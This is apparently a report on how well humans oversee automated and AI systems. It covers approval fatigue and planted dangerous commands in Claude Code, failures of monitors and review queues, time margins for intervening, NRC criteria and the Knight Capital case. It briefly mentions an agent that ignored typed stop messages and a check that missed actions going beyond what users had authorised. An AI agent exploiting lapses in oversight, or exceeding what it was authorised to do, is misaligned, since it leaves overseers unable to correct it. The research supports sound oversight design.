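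Programming agents provide some of the best data on this because they can produce many approval prompts. Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and it described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later put the figure at 97%.

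A high approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention, since most commands are probably harmless. Testing their attention requires showing them a command they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

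The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester refused 6 that the check allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring commands to pass both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, which is only about half a percentage point more than the check caught alone.

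There are several reasons not to take 13.6% as the rate at which developers catch dangerous commands in general:

- The testers were not working on their own projects. Somebody whose own files are at stake may read more carefully, and may recognise that a command would delete something important.
- They may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, in which case approving everything was a reasonable way to finish the job.
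- Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results while announcing that it would make auto mode the default. The company has a commercial interest in users approving fewer commands by hand.
- The comparison covers only clearly dangerous commands. It doesn't show how often the testers or the check would refuse a safe one, and in an earlier evaluation the check missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

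Fatigue and habit are plausible explanations for the fall from 17% to 5%, but the published numbers don't rule out differences between the testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others in some way, for example by clicking through prompts faster.

Even so, only a very large correction would turn 13.6% into reliable oversight. Behaviour outside the study is also consistent with people finding the prompts a nuisance. In Anthropic's usage data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

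The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of this gap must arise because users can reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach. But a plan also comes at a natural pause and describes the work in terms of what the user wants. An organisation with limited reviewer attention would probably do better to have its reviewers assess one readable plan than 50 separate commands, as long as something else checks that the agent then follows the plan.

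### Do experienced users oversee better?

Users change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

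Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, and approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them. If this interpretation is right, the rise does not mean that people have given up on oversight.

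However, less comforting explanations would fit the data about as well. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but users who have turned prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Changing the setting would therefore increase interruptions somewhat, even if users paid no more attention than before. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards step-by-step approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

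People also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step personally.

The figures don't include a count of the harmful actions that users should have stopped. Without it, an interruption rate of 9% could mean that people catch nearly every problem or that they miss most of them. This change rate is ambiguous in the same way as the refund reviewer's 21 changed payments. The study with planted commands had a known number of dangerous cases, but it tested people who approved prompts one at a time, so it doesn't measure how well an experienced user catches problems while watching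 an agent run. A similar test of such users, with harmless errors planted in the middle of a long task, would be more informative than either dataset.

The shift from approving to monitoring may not carry over to work outside software development. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, but Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or to take a different form where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

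### When interventions become rare

Flagging fewer cases shortens the queue, but an overseer who almost never has to act may stop looking closely and may be out of practice when a serious case arrives.

Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer would see a dangerous prompt about once every five working days and, at the detection rate in Anthropic's study, catch one roughly every seven weeks. In between, thousands of approvals would seem correct, including approvals of dangerous prompts that happened to do no visible damage, and this would reinforce a habit of approving without reading.

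As automation improves, people need to intervene less often. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer approach by itself, and returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The person then takes over in the middle of an unusual session, perhaps after hours of not following the work.

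Waymo avoids part of the attention problem by not asking its remote staff to watch cars. According to its letter to Senator Markey, an available agent answers a car's request, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Even if each car seldom needs help, someone who serves the whole fleet can handle requests regularly and stay in practice. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and nobody is watching if its software gets a situation wrong, as Cruise's did when it classified a collision with a pedestrian as a side impact.

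Pooling also doesn't help with interventions that are rare across the entire fleet. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour. According to the letter, nobody had used it outside training. Any skill the staff have with this tool, and any evidence that they could use it under pressure, therefore comes from training. Waymo does give its agents recurrent training and requires them to pass a certification test for each type of request.

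Long shifts may make it harder to stay alert. Interiano wrote to the senator that Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. The company tries to counter fatigue with breaks away from the workstation, a ban on distractions and training in managing tiredness. These precautions are reasonable, but the letter contains no measurements of how quickly or accurately people respond near the end of a shift.

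An organisation can measure this by planting test cases, as Anthropic's vendor did. In the refund queue, a planted case would be a plainly wrong payment that the system will never actually send. Planted cases give the reviewer something to find and show the organisation what share of wrong payments the reviewer catches. But one planted case an hour raises the load from 12 cases to 13, which lengthens the average time from flag to decision from 20 minutes to 30. Planting one case per shift adds very little load, but the results build up slowly. If the reviewer has caught 15 of the 20 planted cases after 20 shifts, the true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

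## How much effort does an intervention take?

The queue calculations measured effort in minutes per case, but two interventions that take the same number of minutes can demand very different things of a person. Following the definition by Gaube and colleagues, we can split effort into three components:

- Cognitive work means understanding the situation, planning a response and predicting its effects.
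- Working time is how long the task occupies the overseer, including any time spent watching or looking for information.
- Physical action is whatever the overseer has to do bodily, such as clicking, steering or walking to a machine.

When Summer Yue ran to her computer to stop her agent, her effort was mostly physical, since she already knew what was wrong. Other interventions take almost no physical effort but a lot of thought. The operator of the industrial pump can dismiss the AI system's replacement alert with one click, but first she spends an hour working out whether the pump will fail and what would happen if it did. She takes 20 minutes to compare the readings with those from earlier failures, 15 minutes to find out whether somebody changed the load on the pump that morning, 15 minutes to inspect it, and 10 minutes to check what a breakdown would cost and how soon a spare could arrive.

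If the plant records only the click, the intervention looks effortless. An alert that showed the readings from earlier failures next to the current ones could save the operator most of the first 20 minutes, but a better button wouldn't help her.

### Six levels of mental effort

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a book chapter by Thomas Herrmann, sorts interventions into six levels of mental effort. He illustrates the first three levels with parking and the others with smart homes. He also gives the example of a warehouse that uses AI to order and deliver goods.

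| Level | What the person does | Parking or smart home | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects an output | Stops the car until a group of children has passed | Delays one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Parks the car by hand to protect the soil around a tree | Changes the timing or quantity of one order |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | Makes the car turn further from the tree this time | Enters a rule that certain goods no longer have priority |
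| 4 | Makes a change to find out what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needless | Avoids a route to see whether rush-hour deliveries get faster |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect in future cases | Reduces the watering for several days | Delays certain types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Makes a change that affects several processes | Delays several appliances until the sun is back | Holds an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

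The ordering is based on action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan, act and learn from feedback. Herrmann treats the amount of planning as the deciding factor. Someone who pauses a parking car only has to decide when it may continue, while someone who changes a rule has to predict what the rule will do. If the rule's effects appear only days later, there is little feedback to correct a bad prediction.

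He derived the levels from the theory and did not test them on people. Exceptions are easy to find. Reducing the watering for a few days is at level 5 and driving through a construction site is at level 2, yet most people would probably find the watering easier. The ordering is more plausible within a single system. An experienced driver can park by hand largely out of habit, but to tell the car how far from the tree to turn, she has to think about how the car will behave.

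The pump alert is a different kind of exception because rejecting an output is at level 1, but the operator needed an hour to decide whether to do it. Herrmann assumes that people set their goal and understand the situation before the intervention starts, which leaves most of that hour out of his levels. So the levels are a better guide to the effort of carrying out an intervention than to the effort of deciding on one.

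The level can also depend on facts that the overseer doesn't know. Delaying one warehouse order is easy if nothing else depends on it. If three other deliveries depend on it, the same action has the side effects of a level 6 intervention, and an overseer who doesn't work them out first will cause them by accident.

A demanding intervention can still save effort overall. Suppose it takes two hours to correct and test the refund agent's rule about late parcels. If each review takes 4 minutes, the correction has saved as much time as it took once it has kept 30 cases out of the queue.

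### The cost of an interruption

Many overseers have other work to do. When a case comes in, they have to leave that work, take in a new situation and later remember where they were. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, a method for teaching robots with limited human help, express the burden on the person like this:

Burden = number of interruptions × (switching time + time per intervention)

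Switching time includes both leaving the earlier task and returning to it. Suppose the refund reviewer also answers customers' emails and needs 2 minutes in total to switch to a flagged payment and back. Twelve reviews of 4 minutes each take 48 minutes, but if each one is a separate interruption, the total is 12 × (2 + 4) = 72 minutes, which no longer fits into an hour. Handling the payments in groups of four reduces the total to 3 × (2 + 16) = 54 minutes, but the earliest payment in each group has to wait for the others and may become final in the meantime.

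Hoque and colleagues also measured how interruptions affected people's other work. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. When no robot needed help, the participants played a card-matching memory game. The study compared three methods by which a robot decides when to ask for help, running each for 350 time steps.

| Method | Interruptions | Steps spent helping robots | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
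|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

Participants found nearly twice as many pairs with ThriftyDAgger as with SafeDAgger. Fewer interruptions can't explain all of this, because the participants also had more time to play, about 171 free steps instead of 116. Per free step, they found about 27% more pairs. But LazyDAgger more than halved interruptions compared with SafeDAgger, and the pairs per free step rose by only about 5%. With ten participants, these results are too noisy for us to estimate how much one interruption slows a person's play.

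Participants reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, and the researchers suspect that SafeDAgger's frequent switching caused this. In a fourth condition, participants had no card game and watched all three robots continuously, deciding for themselves when to step in. Even without the game, they found this more taxing than answering requests from ThriftyDAgger or LazyDAgger.

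### When there is twice as much to review

AI tools can make oversight take more effort just by producing more work for people to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it.

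By April 2026, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold because more developers were also contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount to read probably increased more than the number of pull requests did.

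The company kept up mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without a comment than before.

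This looks like a limit on how much careful reviewing people can fit into a month. However, a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the study did not measure how many minutes reviewers spent on each change. It found that pull requests the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, including any time spent waiting for someone to return to them.

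The thinner reviewing did not visibly harm the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly. But He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

They regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. They also did not assign AI tools at random. When they compare developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate is that AI multiplies output by 1.46, well below the raw doubling. A company with smaller gains in output would presumably put less pressure on its reviewers.

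Evidence from public code is mixed on how much people review AI-written work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI-related code from 224 organisations, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

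It is also unclear whether a single AI-written change takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company.

### Effort while the system is still learning

People also intervene before an AI system goes into use. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and some of the errors may be unacceptable. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent such errors by having a person watch an AI agent learn Atari games, which they had slowed down. The person blocked every action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic, and the system carried out a safe action instead. In Pong, for example, the agent had to keep its paddle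 away from the bottom of the screen. The researchers then trained a separate model, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and replace the person.

The researchers estimated the human labour with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time the person spends watching (C) is the time per observation (t) multiplied by the number of observations for each catastrophic one (ρ) and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs (N). In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was a little over four hours.

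The amount of human labour depends heavily on ρ, the fraction of observations that are catastrophic. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ fell to about one in 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 catastrophic examples would have taken about 110 days of round-the-clock watching, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. A safer agent would have made the person's job longer because the Blocker still needs examples of what to block, and a safer agent produces them less often.

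A person can also improve the Blocker by correcting its training labels instead of watching for longer. In Road Runner, an early version failed after the agent found a way to die in a corner of the screen that the Blocker did not recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. It still did not prevent every death, although the method prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders.

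ThriftyDAgger reduces human effort by having the robot request help, so nobody has to watch it all the time. The user sets a target rate, such as requests in 1% of time steps. The robot estimates how unfamiliar its situation is and how likely it is to fail, and requests help if either estimate is higher than in 99% of the situations it has been in before. In one simulated task with a 1% target, unfamiliarity triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%, for a total of almost twice the target.

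The budget limits how often the robot hands over control, but not how long the person has to help each time. During training on that task, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person 0.88 times and needed 43.6 human actions per successful attempt, while SafeDAgger interrupted 3.89 times and needed 19.8 actions. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger was less work only if each switch took the person more than about 8 time steps. The extra help may have been worthwhile, since the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger.

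Newer methods let software do more of the correcting. In HIL-SERL, a common baseline, a person watches a robot learn and takes control when it goes wrong. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that estimates whether the robot is making progress. If progress stalls, the model looks up a promising position from earlier interventions and steers the robot towards it. Across five tasks with a real robot arm, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

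In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let the software learn during training when to help the robot. In their experiments, people controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%.

Making better use of each correction can also save labour. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that its method lowered the share of steps controlled by a human from 47.1% to 32.3% and the average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. Multiplying these averages suggests that human control fell from roughly 38 minutes to 20.

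These percentages exclude the time people spend watching. In an hour of training, 0.77% is about 28 seconds of steering. But Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety override, and if someone has to sit next to the robot in case of an emergency, the employer still pays for the full hour. The software also deals mainly with robots that are stuck, whereas Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent catastrophes.

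More human effort does not guarantee better guidance either. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot control corrected a simulated robot as it learned. Only 51.8% to 69.9% of their corrections were better than the action the robot had chosen. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, so they may often have correctly noticed a problem without knowing the best way to fix it.

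### What does a refund review cost?

If a reviewer costs $45 an hour, a 4-minute refund review costs $3. Reviewing all 120 flagged payments in the ten-hour example costs $360. The reviewer blocked 18 wrong payments, so the organisation paid $20 in review time for each one.

The $3 covers only the minutes spent on the case. At 12 cases an hour, the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the time, and the organisation probably pays for that idle time too, which raises the cost to $3.75 a case. Filling the gaps with more cases would lengthen the queue, and with other work, the reviewer would lose time switching between tasks.

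An average also doesn't show how long the difficult cases take. A refund that takes an hour to understand costs $45 to review, which may be more than the refund is worth. If the organisation expects every review to take 4 minutes, the reviewer has a reason to guess.

The price of a review doesn't reflect the reviewer's fatigue. A review at the end of a long shift still costs $3, even though the reviewer may be tired and less likely to notice a wrong payment. The organisation either misses more errors or schedules breaks and shorter shifts to prevent them.

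Training also costs money, and it adds more per case when people intervene less often. Suppose a reviewer needs 40 hours of training, which costs $1,800 in wages. Spread over 20,000 cases, roughly a year's work at 12 an hour, this adds 9 cents to each review. Spread over 500 cases, it adds $3.60 and more than doubles the cost of each review. Staff had used Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a high-speed road only in training, so all the staff time spent on it was practice.

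## Is there enough time to intervene?

A $3 review can't stop a refund that has already become final. To find out whether an intervention can still arrive in time, we compare two durations. The time available runs from the start of a problem to the point after which intervening no longer prevents the harm. The time required is how long people need to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, act and see the action take effect. The difference is the time margin:

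Time margin = time available − time required

An intervention comes too late if it takes longer than the time available. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what overseers can do. A warning that appears two minutes before the harm is of little use to someone who needs five minutes to understand it.

### Where the time goes

The time required has five parts. In the refund example, with 12 flagged cases arriving at random each hour, a case takes 20 minutes on average, and we can suppose that the time splits like this:

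| Step | What happens | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The flagged payment waits until the reviewer opens it | 16 minutes |
| Understanding | The reviewer reads the claim, the receipt and the agent's reason | 3 minutes |
| Decision | The reviewer chooses whether to block the payment | 30 seconds |
| Action | The reviewer enters the decision | 20 seconds |
| Effect | The payment system carries it out and confirms it | 10 seconds |

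The wait counts as detection time because an automatic check has flagged the payment but no person has seen it yet. With 30 minutes available, the average margin is 10 minutes.

A better button that cuts the time to block a payment from 20 seconds to 10 would shorten the average review by less than 2 seconds, because the reviewer blocks only about one flagged payment in six. A clearer summary of each case that cuts the time needed to understand it from 3 minutes to 2 would help far more, because it saves a minute on every case, including those the reviewer lets through. Shorter reviews also shorten the queue, so the average time from flag to decision would fall from 20 minutes to 7.5.

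A fast stop control shortens only the action step, so it is worth improving when that step is the slow one, as it was for Summer Yue, who had to run to her computer. A button that works in one second barely helps someone who needs 20 minutes to find out whether anything is wrong.

The effect step can also take longer than the person pressing the button realizes. If the payment system processed blocking orders only once every 15 minutes, a reviewer who ordered a block after 20 minutes might still lose the money.

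### What an average of 20 minutes hides

An average of 20 minutes looks comfortable against a limit of 30, but some cases take much longer than the average. Under the earlier queueing assumptions, with capacity μ and arrivals λ per hour, the share that takes longer than t hours is:

Share finished too late = exp(−(μ − λ) × t)

With a capacity of 15 cases an hour and a limit of half an hour, this formula gives the earlier figures. At 12 cases an hour, the result is exp(−(15 − 12) × 0.5), or 22%. At 14 cases an hour, it is exp(−(15 − 14) × 0.5), or 61%.

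At 12 cases an hour, half take less than 14 minutes, but one in 20 takes more than an hour. The quick cases lower the average but don't make up for the slow ones, because blocking one payment 25 minutes before it would have gone out doesn't recover another that went out 5 minutes ago.

Over ten hours, 120 flagged payments arrive and 24 of them are wrong. If the wrong ones wait as long as the others, about 5 become final before the reviewer decides on them, however good the reviewer's judgement is. If 14 payments arrive an hour instead of 12, 28 are wrong over the same ten hours and about 17 become final before the reviewer decides.

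The organisation could cut the late share to 5% by flagging 9 cases an hour instead of 12, holding payments for an hour instead of 30 minutes, or shortening the average review from 4 minutes to 3 minutes 20 seconds. Shortening the review seems to have the fewest drawbacks, provided the reviewer doesn't save the time by reading less carefully.

### How nuclear safety tests the time margin

A reviewer who meets the limit 78% of the time can intervene, but not dependably. US nuclear regulators use separate words for these two standards.

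In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to protect such systems by putting fire barriers between them, or by spacing them apart and installing detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment. Some plants relied instead on workers going out into the plant during a fire to operate valves and switches by hand. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) gives the agency's staff criteria for judging whether such a plan would work.

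The NRC calls an action feasible if an analysis and a demonstration show that people can perform it within the time available. It calls an action reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. An organisation that wants to depend on human oversight needs interventions to be reliable.

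Most of the NRC's criteria have a counterpart in the refund example. Suppose the reviewer has to pause all payments when a courier's tracking system fails.

| What the NRC asks for | Counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Enough time to diagnose the problem and act, with some to spare | A hold that takes effect well within 30 minutes |
| Equipment that still works in a fire and that workers can reach | A hold function that works during the outage and from wherever the reviewer is |
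| Instruments that show the need for action and whether it worked | An alert about the outage and a confirmation that payments have stopped |
| Communications that the fire can't disable | A way to reach the manager that doesn't depend on the failing system |
| Tools and protective gear in a known place | Logins and permissions that the reviewer already has |
| Written procedures and training | A short rule for when to hold payments, which the reviewer has practised |
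| Enough staff without conflicting duties | A reviewer who isn't also answering customers' emails during an outage |
| Periodic demonstrations | Unannounced drills |

The NRC also asks whether heat, smoke, radiation or darkness would stop people from working, which matters less in an office.

The agency generally gives plants no credit for manual actions that use equipment exposed to the fire. The same principle would rule out a stop procedure that works only if the faulty agent obeys it, such as Yue's typed messages.

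### What a demonstration has to include

In a demonstration, a randomly chosen crew carries out the whole response, from the first sign of fire to the check that the action has worked, and the plant times each part. The demonstration should be no easier than responding to a real fire. The plant should not pick the crew from those that trained most recently or collect the tools in advance. If a valve's handwheel tends to be stiff, the crew should have to turn a stiff one, and people who would normally be at the other end of the site should start there. If the crew can't safely perform a step while the reactor is running, several people should independently estimate how long it would take.

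Even a realistic demonstration leaves out problems that workers may face in a real fire, such as smoke, a locked door or a faulty radio. Some crews are also slower than others. The NRC therefore wants extra time on top of the demonstrated time.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't fix how much longer the available time should be than the time taken in a demonstration. In 2004, while considering a formal rule that it later abandoned, it asked a panel of experts to estimate the delays that a demonstration would miss. Their answers suggested that the available time should be about twice the demonstrated time. The NRC describes the panel's reasoning as a useful illustration but says that analysts need not always show a factor of 2. The figure comes from expert judgement about fires, so we have no particular reason to think it is right for AI systems.

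Doubling the time measured in a drill can still serve as a first check. Suppose the refund reviewer needs 12 minutes from the first alert about the courier to the confirmation that all payments are on hold. Twice that is 24 minutes, which is within the 30-minute limit. If the drill takes 18 minutes, the hold is still feasible, but twice that is 36 minutes, and a moderate delay could use up the 12-minute margin.

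If a demonstration fails, the NRC suggests changing the action, for example by adding staff or storing equipment closer to where workers need it. If that isn't enough, the plant should use another form of protection, such as a fire barrier.

Plants can also save time by removing the need for a diagnosis. The NRC distinguishes preventive actions, which operators take because of a fire in a particular area, from reactive actions, which they take after diagnosing a change in the plant's equipment. Similarly, an organisation can decide in advance that any tracking outage is reason enough to hold payments. The reviewer can then act without working out which refunds the outage has affected, but some customers with valid claims will wait longer.

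### Where AI systems differ from a fire

The NRC measures the time available from the moment a cue for action appears. Its sample timeline starts when the fire is detected and shows any undetected growth as an earlier period that isn't counted. The agency does tell analysts to allow for slow fire detectors, but a fire in a nuclear plant usually produces noticeable smoke or heat, or sets off an alarm. An AI system may go wrong without any obvious signal. If we counted from the first alert, a fault that nobody noticed for a month could appear to leave plenty of time, so we count from when the problem begins.

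The time available is also harder to calculate. Engineers can model how a reactor's temperature and pressure change when a pump fails, so they can estimate how long operators have to act. The refund agent's time limit is known too, because every payment becomes final after 30 minutes. But when an agent has broad access to a company's computers, its next action may be harmless or may delete something that nobody can restore, and there is no accepted way to calculate how long people have before that happens.

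AI systems also change more quickly than nuclear plants. A plant's corridors and valves stay much the same from year to year, but a new model or permission can make an agent faster overnight. The NRC recommends repeating demonstrations of complex actions, partly to check that the plant's layout and conditions haven't changed. A drill run before an AI agent's last major update may no longer be a good guide to whether people can intervene in time.

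The NRC considers a short justification enough when operators have several hours and the action is simple. It acknowledges that an evaluation with these criteria may not be possible when the action is complicated and operators have tens of minutes at most. Many interventions in AI systems are like this second case or allow even less time.

### A rougher check with four indicators

A full demonstration takes preparation, and an organisation may first want to know which of its systems need one. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, propose four indicators of whether people are likely to intervene in time. One of their own examples is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and we can rate the refund agent in the same way:

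| Indicator | How to rate it | Robot vacuum cleaner | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay between the AI's output and its effect | Order of magnitude, such as seconds, minutes or hours | Seconds | Minutes |
| Observability of the system's inner state | 0 (black box) to 5 (trivially easy to understand) | 3 | 3 |
| Human attention when nothing seems wrong | Hours of monitoring per day, or the interval between checks | Intermittent, weeks | None for payments that nobody flags |
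| Correctability | 0 (impossible to correct) to 5 (trivially easy) | 5 | 4, because staff can decide refunds by hand |

Based on the ratings, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend an additional oversight component or a monitoring protocol if the time delay is very small and people can't observe the system well or pay it little attention, unless the system's effects are trivial. They also recommend maintaining a backup that doesn't use AI if correctability is low and nobody can take the system offline.

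The four indicators correspond roughly to parts of the time margin. The time delay largely determines how much time is available. Attention affects how soon people detect a problem, observability affects how long they need to understand it, and correctability affects the action and its result. None of the indicators covers the decision to intervene, so a system could score well on all four and still do harm because nobody knows who is allowed to switch it off.

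The ratings also need to be compared with each other, which the two rules do only loosely. An overseer who checks a system once a week will almost always be too late if it can cause harm within minutes, even if the system's inner workings are perfectly clear. On an assembly line, a few seconds between steps may be enough for an operator who is watching.

Another weakness of correctability is that Williams and Yampolskiy rate it by how easily people can switch off or replace the AI, not by whether they can undo what it has done. They gave the Roomba the top score because its owner can reset it or clean the floor by hand. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. Similarly, the refund agent's score of 4 reflects that customers can still get refunds if the agent is off, but it doesn't measure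 whether the organisation can recover money already sent.

### Seconds on the road

Cars that drive themselves part of the time show how short the time available can be. When the automation reaches its limits, the car signals the driver to take over. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies of such takeovers, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in that time.

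Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and they reacted faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual warning. Both results concern the early steps, before the driver touches the brake. The takeover time ends when the driver starts to act, so it excludes the time the car needs to slow down or change direction. As in the refund queue, an average of 2.7 seconds doesn't mean that 3 seconds of warning is enough for most drivers in most situations.

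Drivers can intervene at all because they are sitting in front of the controls and usually understand a road at a glance. Williams and Yampolskiy add that a driver who relies on automation gets less practice and then has to take over in the situations the automation can't handle. A remote overseer first has to work out what is happening. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the crash, but the car was already moving again.

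### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault made its automated order system keep buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

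Knight Capital's system was conventional software, not AI in today's sense, but the case is useful because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what people knew and when. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight could have detected the fault before it lost any money. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named an error in the order system. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to find the cause, about twice as long as the failure lasted. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

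When the market opened, senior staff noticed that one account was rapidly filling up with shares. They couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from because the account held positions from several sources. Their main monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts and didn't display each account's limits. It also fell behind when trading volume was high, so its reports were inaccurate that morning.

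Knight had no procedure to guide staff through such an incident. The technology team looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market and sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from seven servers that had been working correctly. The fault was on an eighth server, where a technician had forgotten to install the new code, and removing it from the other seven caused the same fault there.

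A faster off switch would have saved Knight little unless someone had decided to use it. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, staff could have disconnected the system first and looked for the cause afterwards. If they had disconnected it after 10 minutes, and the losses had built up evenly, Knight would have lost roughly $100 million instead of $460 million.

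Even ten minutes is expensive at this speed, which is why the SEC also criticised the lack of automatic limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, growing on average by $2 million in less than a second. No person could have enforced the limit by watching a screen. People can set the limit beforehand and decide when trading may resume, but software has to stop the orders.

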